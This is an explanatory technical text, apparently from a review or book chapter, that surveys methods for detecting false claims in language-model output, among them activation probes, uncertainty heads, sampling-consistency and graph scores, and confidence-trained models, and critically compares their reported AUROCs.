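Before producing token probabilities, a model computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. Liang and colleagues point out that a model computes its next-token distribution from the last hidden state, so the hidden state contains at least as much information as the distribution. In one of their examples, a small model gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time. The consistency of its answers gives no sign of uncertainty, but its hidden state resembles those from uncertain cases.

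A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract such information. For the simplest kind, a linear probe, they collect activations for statements that they know to be true or false, and fit weights w and a constant b in

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at one token and one layer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (0.5, 1, 2) with b = −0.5, the sum would be 0.5 and the score 0.62. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. Training a linear probe doesn't change the language model.

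Activations contain so many numbers that a probe might find a pattern in anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing Llama's learned weights with random ones. Probes for true and false statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes depend on something the model learned.

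### Where a probe can read

Every probe has to read activations at a particular token, and the choice of token determines what the probe's score can apply to. The table uses the sentence "She studied botany, chemistry and law there."

| Where the probe reads | What the model has processed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Only the question | There is no claim yet |
| The token that gives the answer, such as "law" | The text up to "law" | Someone has to find that token |
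| The last token | The whole sentence | Three claims get one score |
| Every token | A little more text each time | The scores still have to become claim scores |

Many researchers read the activation at the last token because these models only pass information forward, so only the last token can draw on the whole statement. In "She studied botany, chemistry and law there", the activation at "law" can depend on the words before it but not on "there". Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested this choice by altering activations to make models switch their answers about simple facts. Of the last five positions, the final token gave the strongest effect, and the best layers were 60–75% of the way through the model.

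Reading the activations at the last token works well when the sentence states one simple fact. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that linear probes could separate statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false versions almost perfectly. A probe trained on these also worked for sentences that joined two such facts with "and". But it gave one score for the whole sentence, so a low score wouldn't show which half was false.

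Probes did worse on statements that require counting. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when tested on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed.

Reading activations at the answer token suits short questions, where the answer is one name or number. A biography has no single answer token, so a probe for long texts usually has to score every token.

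### Scoring entities while the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to work while a model writes a long answer. The probes detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than false claims. A program can extract claims only after the model finishes a sentence, and extraction rewords them, so they no longer correspond to the original tokens. An entity has a clear start and end, and a probe can score it as soon as it appears. Obeso and colleagues also expected most false claims to contain an invented or misused entity.

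They made the labels as follows:

1. Several open models answered prompts about specialized topics, famous people, research literature and court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web, copied out each entity, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify.
3. A program searched the answer for each copied entity and discarded any that it couldn't match confidently.
4. Each token in an entity received the entity's label. Entities that Claude couldn't verify counted as false.

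Under the last rule, a true but obscure detail can count as an error. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. Labels for real answers probably contain similar mistakes, in both the training and test data.

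Even a correct label can be too broad. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, perhaps only the final "02" needs to change. Training the probe to give every token in the phrase a high score would penalize it for finding nothing wrong with "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of the token penalties) + ω × (sum of the span penalties)

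The penalty for a score p is −log p if the label is false and −log(1 − p) if it is true. For a span, p is the highest score of any of its tokens. A false span needs only one high score to have a small penalty, while a true span needs low scores throughout. For example, if "born", "in", "20" and "02" have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and the phrase is false, the four token penalties add up to 6.32, but the span penalty is only 0.11. If the phrase is true, the span penalty is 2.30 because of the 0.9 score for "02".

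The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the probe learns from every token, and later it can concentrate on the most informative one. (The token penalties also count ten times as much inside entities, since most tokens are outside them.)

To score a whole entity, Obeso and colleagues again take the maximum token score. This avoids the problem with averaging, which would give "born in 2002" a score of only 0.33. But longer entities have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token of a true entity independently had a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, a 5-token entity would cause a false alarm 23% of the time and a 13-token entity 49% of the time. Half of the labelled spans had five tokens or fewer, and about a tenth had more than 13. The span penalty should reduce this effect because it trains the probe to give every token of a true entity a low score.

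### Results against the baselines

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with token scores and with semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and groups them by meaning. They tested a linear probe and a LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the language model's weights. The table gives the AUROC for text generated by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
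|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead is largest on long answers. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. The medical result is encouraging because the training data contained none of those prompts. The mathematics result suggests that the probes respond to more than invented names, although each solution received a single score, that of its highest-scoring token.

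Semantic entropy may have had an unfair disadvantage on long answers. For each entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before it and sampled ten short continuations, which can differ in meaning because several true facts could come next. The probes were also trained on labels made the same way as the test labels, so unlike the baselines, they could have learned the labelling system's biases. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01, so the results don't depend on quirks of one version of Claude. Relabelling by people or another company's model would be a stronger check.

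The LoRA probe finds 72% of the false entities in the long factual answers, and token entropy finds 30%, when each threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the true ones. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, the LoRA probe would flag about 145 of them, along with 80 true ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

The LoRA probe scores higher, but it can also make the model's writing worse. With the default settings for Llama-3.1-8B, an automatic judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. Adding a penalty for changing the model's next-token distributions raised this to 53% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

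Probes trained only on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of trivia-trained probes on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 behind on long answers. A probe could also detect errors in another model's text nearly as well as in its own model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02–0.04. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to interpret the score as the writing model's confidence, because part of what the probe detects seems to be available to any model that processes the text.

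### What an entity label misses

Many false claims contain only real names, as in "Clovis was the first Carolingian king". Claude's instructions partly address this by requiring an entity to be correct in its context, so "Clovis" could still count as false. But the annotator then has to decide which name to mark, the same arbitrary choice people face when labeling single tokens.

Sometimes Claude labelled a longer phrase instead, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, so if the claim is false, the error is in the connection between the person, the academy and the year. Labelling the whole phrase captures this error, but the unit is then closer to a claim than to an entity.

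Other errors contain no entity. The instructions list people, organizations, locations, dates and events, quantities, and citations as entities. If Ilse Marrant never studied law, the word "law" is false but doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories. If she did complete a degree, the error in "She did not complete a degree" is the word "not". When two true sentences falsely imply a causal link, there may be no particular word that expresses it.

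Training can make such gaps worse because it treats every token outside a labelled entity as correct. At least early on, it would penalize a probe for giving a false "not" a high score. The omission also wouldn't show up in the test results for long answers, which cover only labelled entities. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore means that the probe ranks entities well, but it doesn't measure how many of a text's false claims the probe would find.

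### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also respond to combinations of activations. They trained both kinds of probe on the model Qwen2.5-7B, using entity labels published by Obeso and colleagues. Their loss gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to classify, uses a softer version of the maximum within a span, and discourages high scores on many tokens at once. They used a search procedure to choose which layer to probe.

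The table gives the share of false tokens found when the threshold wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| Test | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| Further long answers | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Medical answers | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| Trivia answers | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The gains are small except on trivia, where the linear probe did far worse than in Obeso and colleagues' experiments. The scores are for tokens rather than whole entities, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

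Liang and Wang also report AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95 for the MLP probe, but these are hard to interpret. For every probe, the AUROC and the accuracy are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. If the figures are really accuracies, they could be high simply because few tokens are false. If 5% of the tokens were false, a probe that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.95. Even if the figures are AUROCs, the linear probe scores higher than the MLP probe on the medical answers (0.965 compared with 0.955). The paper is therefore weak evidence that nonlinear probes are much better than linear ones. Its results are also limited by the gaps in the entity labels.

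### Reversed scores on negated statements

A probe trained only on positive statements can fail completely on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on positive statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

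A probe's score would behave this way if it depended more on whether the city is in the country than on whether the sentence is true. Suppose the score is 0.3 × truth + 0.6 × match, where truth is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and match is 1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't.

| Statement | Truth | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
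| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The true statement scores higher in the positive pair (AUROC 1) and lower in the negated pair (AUROC 0). Across all four statements, the AUROC is 0.75. A test set with a few negated sentences among many positive ones could therefore produce an excellent average despite complete failure on negation.

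Poulis and colleagues measured two components in the activations. The general component separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing component explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general component was larger. The early layers therefore seem to connect Paris with France before the effect of "not" is fully represented.

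### Whether the probe or the model is to blame

In 2024, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes for truth fail to generalize to negated statements. According to Bao and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann see this failure as a limitation of the probing methods. Bao and colleagues argue instead that the probes fail because weaker language models don't represent truth consistently.

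To check this, they trained four kinds of probe on positive statements about six topics, including cities, animals and inventors, then tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalized |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-trained versions | 4 of 6 |
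| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-trained version | 6 of 6 |

The trend and the similar performance of the four kinds of probe on the stronger models both support their argument. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also read only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two components equally strong. A later layer might have produced successes on the remaining topics.

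Poulis and colleagues' results make it hard to blame either the probe or the model alone. The same kind of probe, trained on the same statements from the same model, gave reversed answers at layer 7 and correct ones in the middle layers. A model can therefore represent truth consistently at some layers but not others. Stronger models may represent truth consistently at an earlier relative depth, which would explain Bao and colleagues' trend, but nobody in this dispute has tested that directly.

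As Levinstein and Herrmann warned, good results on positive statements still don't guarantee good results on negated ones, so including both in the training data is an obvious precaution. Obeso and colleagues read their probes at 95% of the model's depth, so reversed scores from early layers are probably not their main problem with negation. A bigger problem is that "not" usually lies outside the entities they labelled. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on very regular sentences, and natural text expresses negation in many other ways.

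### Heads that score whole claims

Some researchers train on claims directly. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, attach an uncertainty head to a language model, which is a small network that receives a claim's tokens and estimates the chance that the claim is false. GPT-4o splits the training answers into atomic claims, matches each claim to its tokens, and labels it as supported, unsupported or unknown. The head then works in four steps:

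1. For each token in the answer, it collects the model's highest next-token probabilities and its attention weights, which measure how strongly the token draws on each of the few tokens before it.
2. It adds a marker to every token that indicates whether the token belongs to the claim.
3. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, combines information across the whole answer and produces a new list of numbers for each token.
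4. The head averages these lists over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into one score.

This order matters when claims share tokens. In the Marrant sentence, the claims about botany and law share "She", "studied" and "there". Suppose a token-level probe gives "law" a doubt score of 0.9 and every other word 0.1. Averaging over each claim's four tokens then gives the law claim only 0.3 and the botany claim 0.1. The uncertainty head processes the sentence separately for each claim, with different markers, so even "studied" can have a different representation in each. It can also use words outside the claim, such as a "not" that the matching step missed. Shelmanov and colleagues didn't test negation separately, so it's unclear whether the head learns to do this.

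The head was trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B and tested on eight topics. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for four of these topics. CCP is claim-conditioned probability, and SAPLMA is a probe that scores single tokens from their hidden states and averages the scores over the claim.

| Method | Biographies | Cities | Books | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
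| CCP | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The head was best on seven of the eight subjects, and on the eighth it was only 0.01 behind SAPLMA. Another model's head, which was trained only on English biographies, also beat CCP in Russian, Chinese and German. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test claims, some of this lead may again come from learning patterns specific to GPT-4o's labels.

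Hidden states were less useful than attention weights. On a validation set of biographies, a head that used attention weights and probabilities scored 0.642, and one that used only hidden states scored 0.582. Adding hidden states to the first head lowered its score to 0.589. Shelmanov and colleagues suspect that hidden states contain so much information about particular subjects that the head memorizes its training examples. Giving a head more information therefore doesn't guarantee a better score when training data are limited.

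The head added 5% to the running time, compared with 8.6% for CCP, but neither figure includes the time needed to extract claims. The results measure ranking, not calibration. Shelmanov and colleagues expect the head to miss misinformation that the model learned in training.

*Gaokerena* (2026), which adapts the method to Persian medical models, describes a version with a label for each token. It labels tokens in false claims 1 and tokens in supported claims 0, and ignores stopwords and punctuation. This brings back the problem of shared tokens, because "studied" would need both a 1 for the law claim and a 0 for the botany claim. If the stopwords include "not", the head also receives no direct training on that word.

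### Reading before a claim is complete

Some probes read the model's hidden states before it has written anything. *FacLens* (2025) uses the hidden states of a question to predict whether the model's answer will be false. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compares a reading taken just before the answer with one taken after it, at the second-last token. An early reading can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, but it can't measure confidence in a specific claim, because the model hasn't generated one yet.

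Suppose a user asks when Marrant moved to Vienna, and the model will write 1951, the correct year, with probability 0.6 and 1953 with probability 0.4. A perfect probe that reads only the activations from the question gives 0.6 whichever year the model then writes. This forecast is well calibrated, but distinguishing the correct answer from the wrong one requires a reading taken after the model has written the year.

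The same applies in the middle of a sentence. Suppose that after "Marrant studied law in", the model will write "Vienna" with probability 0.8 and "Graz" with probability 0.2, and that the claim is true with probability 0.9 if it ends in "Vienna" and 0.1 if it ends in "Graz". The best possible score at "in" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Once the model has written "Graz", the right score is 0.1. A high score at "in" can therefore precede a claim that is probably false.

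Early readings are still attractive because a program can act on them before the user sees an error. Obeso and colleagues used a program that stopped Llama-3.3-70B and declined to answer as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult factual questions, this reduced the share the model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%.

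Like token probabilities, the activations for a claim don't change when a later sentence denies it, as in the Great Wall of China example. Running the model again on the finished text wouldn't change them either. To take the denial into account, a probe has to read the activation at a later token, which also reflects everything else in the text up to that point.

A system could instead put the completed claim into a new prompt and read the activations there, but the probe would need to be trained on prompts of the same form. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the directions that separated true from false statements in the two cases were almost unrelated, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present.

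## Measuring confidence in claims without token probabilities

Some confidence methods use only the text a model writes. They work with commercial models whose owners don't provide token probabilities or activations, and they don't require matching claims to tokens. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares four approaches. For each claim in an answer, a program can count how many other answers support it, build a graph of claims and answers, turn the claim into a question, or have the model state its confidence.

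### Counting the answers that support a claim

If a model has learned a fact well, it will probably mention that fact again when it answers the same prompt a second time. It is less likely to repeat an invented detail. To score the claim that Marrant studied law in Vienna, a program can use this tendency in three steps:

1. It sends the original prompt again and collects more biographies, for example ten.
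2. For each of these samples, an entailment model estimates the probability that the sample entails the claim.
3. The program averages the probabilities.

For m samples y₁ to yₘ, this gives

confidence = [P(y₁ entails the claim) + … + P(yₘ entails the claim)] / m

Samples that don't mention law are hard to interpret. Suppose that four of ten samples state that she studied law, one denies it and five don't mention it. The average entailment probability counts omissions against the claim and gives about 0.4. Subtracting the average contradiction probability from 1 counts them in the claim's favor and gives about 0.9. Dividing the entailment probability by the sum of the entailment and contradiction probabilities is meant to leave neutral samples out, but both probabilities are very small for a sample that doesn't mention law. Probabilities of 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction would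 give 0.67, although the sample contains no information about law.

Bouchard and colleagues tested all three, and the average entailment probability ranked claims best for every model and dataset, so omission was useful evidence against a claim. But the score depends on both uncertainty about a fact and whether responses mention it, so a true detail that few biographies include will score low.

The score also depends on the size of the unit. If a sentence contains three true claims, and each appears independently in 80% of the samples, only 51% of the samples will entail the whole sentence. Long sentences get low scores for much the same reason that long texts get low products of token probabilities.

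Entailment models can perform poorly on long texts, so a variant for sentences compares each sentence only with the most similar sentence in each sample. This variant would miss a denial in a later sentence. If a sample contains "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. This is a myth", the most similar sentence supports the false claim. An entailment model given the whole sample can at least take the denial into account.

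### Linking claims and answers in a graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, developed the counting method further in 2024. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits several of the answers into claims and merges the lists, leaving out claims that are already there.
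3. A program draws a link between an answer and a claim whenever the answer entails the claim.
4. It scores each claim by its position in the resulting graph.

The number of links to a claim is simply the number of answers that support it. Closeness centrality also uses indirect connections, by measuring how many links separate the claim from everything else in the graph. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use,

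closeness = (smallest possible total distance) / (actual total distance)

The total is smallest when a claim is one link from every answer and two links from every other claim. With four answers and four claims, the smallest total is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. The table shows an invented example.

| Claim about Marrant | Answers that entail it | Share of answers | Total distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
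| She moved to Vienna | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| She studied botany | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.71 |
| She studied law | 1 | 0.25 | 18 | 0.56 |
| She taught at a school | 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.50 |

Only one answer supports the law claim and only one supports the teaching claim, but law scores higher because the answer that mentions it also mentions botany, which two other answers support. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to be further from other claims than true ones are, so these links are useful on average. But they would mislead in the Marrant biography, where the false claim about law appears among true ones.

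With ten answers to each prompt, counting had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on biographies by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, while closeness had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. Closeness probably does better partly because it breaks ties. Counting ten yes-or-no verdicts gives only eleven possible scores, so many claims get the same one.

### Turning a claim into a question

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long texts by asking about each claim separately. For the claim about law, the steps are:

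1. A language model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "What did Ilse Marrant study in Vienna?"
2. The original model answers this question several times.
3. An entailment model groups the answers that have the same meaning.
4. A program computes the entropy over the groups.

If four of six answers are "law" and two are "medicine", the entropy is 0.64. If all six agree, it is zero. Each answer has to address what she studied, so the claim doesn't lose support just because a biography left out her subject. However, the entropy can be high even when the model is confident in every answer. If Marrant really studied botany, chemistry and law, the model could name each subject in two of the six answers, which would give an entropy of 1.10.

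### Having the model state its confidence

The simplest approach is to show the model a claim and ask how likely it is to be correct. Bouchard and colleagues offered six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", in steps of 20 percentage points.

Having a model state its confidence in each claim while it splits a text into claims saves time but makes the stated confidence almost useless. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on biographies, the AUROC was only about 0.54, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 when they asked for confidence after the splitting was finished.

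### Results for five models

Bouchard and colleagues tested these approaches on two datasets. One has 500 requests for biographies, and the other has 400 requests for facts, 100 each about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so the results may not hold for obscure subjects.

For each prompt, five models each wrote one answer to be scored and ten samples. For the question method, the models gave six answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compared each claim and each sentence with the relevant Wikipedia article.

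The table gives AUROCs for the biographies. Its last column gives the average AUROC over the five models for the science and geography questions. For approaches with several variants, the table shows the best one.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: support across samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
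| Claims: graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Claims: questions | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Claims: stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentences: support across samples | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Sentences: closest sentence in each sample | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sentences: questions | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
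| Sentences: stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Counting support and using the graph are clearly the best methods for claims, and they perform almost equally well. The graph's lead of up to 0.01 on biographies could come from choosing the best of five graph measures on the test data. Bouchard and colleagues also counted support with probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which leaves fewer ties for a graph to break.

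Most of these scores are mediocre. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that methods designed for short answers work less well when adapted to long ones.

Scores for sentences were worse than scores for claims, partly because one false claim makes a whole sentence false. The sentence labels were also less reliable. GPT-4o regraded samples of the same material and agreed with Gemini on 89–92% of the claims but only 82–85% of the sentences.

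Methods that ranked claims well were not always well calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error by grouping claims by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of true claims. Average support had an error of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies. PageRank, a graph measure, had an error of 0.71 on the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, although its AUROC was 0.77. PageRank scores add up to 1 across the graph, so with dozens of claims and answers each score is close to zero.

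Filtering an answer only requires ranking its claims by confidence. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. A typical biography had 22 claims, about 16 of them true. Filtering would leave 11 claims, about 10 of them true, and would remove about five false claims and six true ones.

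A filter needs a threshold, and Bakman and colleagues found that most methods are very sensitive to the threshold when the data used to choose it differ from the data being filtered. Bouchard and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that moving a threshold for claims from one of their datasets to the other lowered F1 by at most 0.028. But about 69% of Llama 4's biography claims were true, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81, and the best threshold reached only 0.85. F1 had little room to fall, so the small drop is weak evidence that thresholds transfer well.

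### How many independent claims a sentence contains

Of the claims in the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, 72.3% were correct, compared with 46.2% of the sentences. If claims were independent, a sentence with n claims would be wholly true with probability 0.723ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.462 gives

n = log 0.462 / log 0.723 ≈ 2.4

The actual count was much higher, at 4.9 claims per sentence (these biographies averaged 21.8 claims in 4.4 sentences). If the claims were independent, only about 20% of the sentences would have been wholly true.

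Some of the gap probably comes from errors clustering in the same sentences, and some from claims that overlap. In the instructions for splitting, an example sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins is split into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this position for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the third is true, the other two must be true.

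The two percentages also cover different material, because only the figure for claims leaves out subjective ones. Llama 4's biographies had about 4.0 claims per sentence, of which about 3.0 were objective. The model's error rates imply 2.4 claims per sentence, so leaving out subjective claims explains much of the gap between 4.0 and 2.4.

### Claims too small for a good question

Questions about sentences ranked better than questions about claims in seven of the ten model-dataset combinations, even though sentences are generally harder to score. Bouchard and colleagues explain this using the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor."

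The claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor is hard to test with a question. The natural question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several correct answers because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model could answer "comedian" one time and "actor" the next and be right both times. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it already contains the claim. Bouchard and colleagues consider such a question meaningless as a test. That goes too far because a model can still answer no, although the wording may encourage it to agree.

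The original sentence lists all five professions. It leads to the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", to which the whole list is the single correct answer. Splitting the sentence into five claims removes the information that makes a good question possible. (Even this question could produce misleading disagreement, if the model named four professions in one answer and a different four in the next.)

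This helps explain why the question method did worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, which used larger claims. Their biographies had about seven claims each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 22 in texts of roughly the same length. Sentences may also have had an advantage because Bouchard and colleagues asked two questions about each sentence and only one about each claim, and averaging over two questions should make a score more reliable.

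### False details that support each other

Counting the samples that support a claim fails when several samples make the same mistake. In an example from *IUQ*, Llama 3.3's biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, called him an Irish architect and added a firm, a tower and two awards that fit that career. All 11 claims in the biography were false. Three of the five samples also called him an architect, which gave that claim a support score of 0.60.

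When the model had to answer "What is Rory Byrne's profession?" separately, it wrote "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The method uses such disagreement as a sign that the model invented details to stay consistent with what it had already written. It works as follows:

1. The model writes five answers, and a program measures each claim's support across them.
2. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one several times.
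3. The model estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and everything before it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction.
4. The final score treats a claim as more doubtful if it has little support or low faithfulness, or if it follows other unfaithful claims. The influence of earlier claims fades with distance.

For the claim that Byrne is an architect, the estimated contradictions were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so faithfulness was only 0.17. These estimates are rough, as the answer "architect" was given 0.5 even though it hardly contradicts the claim. Faithfulness also misses some inventions. A claim about a made-up award scored 0.72 because someone can win several awards, so an answer naming a different one doesn't contradict it. However, only one of the five samples supported this claim, so the invention could be detected from its low support score.

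The table compares average AUROCs on 50 biographies and 50 other topics. Results for CCP, which corrects token probabilities for wording, are averaged over five models, and results for the other methods are averaged over six.

| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
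| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Simply counting supporting samples outperforms CCP by far more than the sampling methods differ from one another, which is good evidence for preferring sampling to token probabilities when the extra computation is feasible. IUQ's further gains are small but consistent, and it has the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

It is less certain that these gains come from detecting details invented to fit earlier text. To test this, *IUQ* compares the standard method with a version that checks the answers against later claims instead of earlier ones. The reversed version did worse in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 3.5 percentage points. But only the standard version also checks the answers against the claim itself. That alone could explain the difference. Carrying doubt forward from earlier claims added less than 0.01 to the average AUROC. The Byrne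 biography is a convincing example of the pattern, but these tests don't show how often it happens.

### Training models to write claims with confidences

A model can also learn to write a list of claims with a confidence for each one, so that nobody has to split its answer afterwards. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained small open models to do this with a method called CURE:

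1. The model learns the format from examples. An automatic fact-checker checks each claim, and a larger model corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
2. The model receives pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and learns to prefer the corrected version.
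3. It then trains for accuracy, with a reward that applies only to the wording of the claims and leaves the confidences alone.

In the last stage, a correct claim adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6. A claim with probability p of being true therefore adds p − 0.6 on average, so including it raises the expected reward only if p is above 0.6. Without the 0.6 deduction for each claim, the model could raise its reward by listing as many claims as possible.

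Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and calibration together, but the model became overconfident, giving about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. The combined reward for each claim included a penalty of (truth − confidence)², where truth is 1 or 0, and this penalty may have been too small to prevent overconfidence. If 84% of claims are true, always stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.147 per claim, compared with 0.134 for always stating 0.84. Correcting the overconfidence would therefore gain only about 0.01 per claim, whereas replacing a false claim with a true one gains a full point. Comparing outputs that contain the same claims avoids this problem because only the confidences differ.

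The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. L2RF is an earlier training method that rewards accuracy, and LitCab adjusts a model's token probabilities.

| Dataset | Correct claims, L2RF | Correct claims, CURE | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.575 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.601 | 0.669 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.693 | 0.676 |

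On biographies, CURE produced many more correct claims, but its confidence scores ranked claims slightly worse than those of LitCab and the untrained model (0.691). Its calibration error was also higher than the untrained model's (0.189 compared with 0.124). The accuracy gains are not straightforward to interpret because the fact-checker judged CURE's claims as the model had written them, but extracted the other methods' claims from ordinary text. A model that learns to write simple, easily verified claims would score better even if its factual knowledge had not improved.

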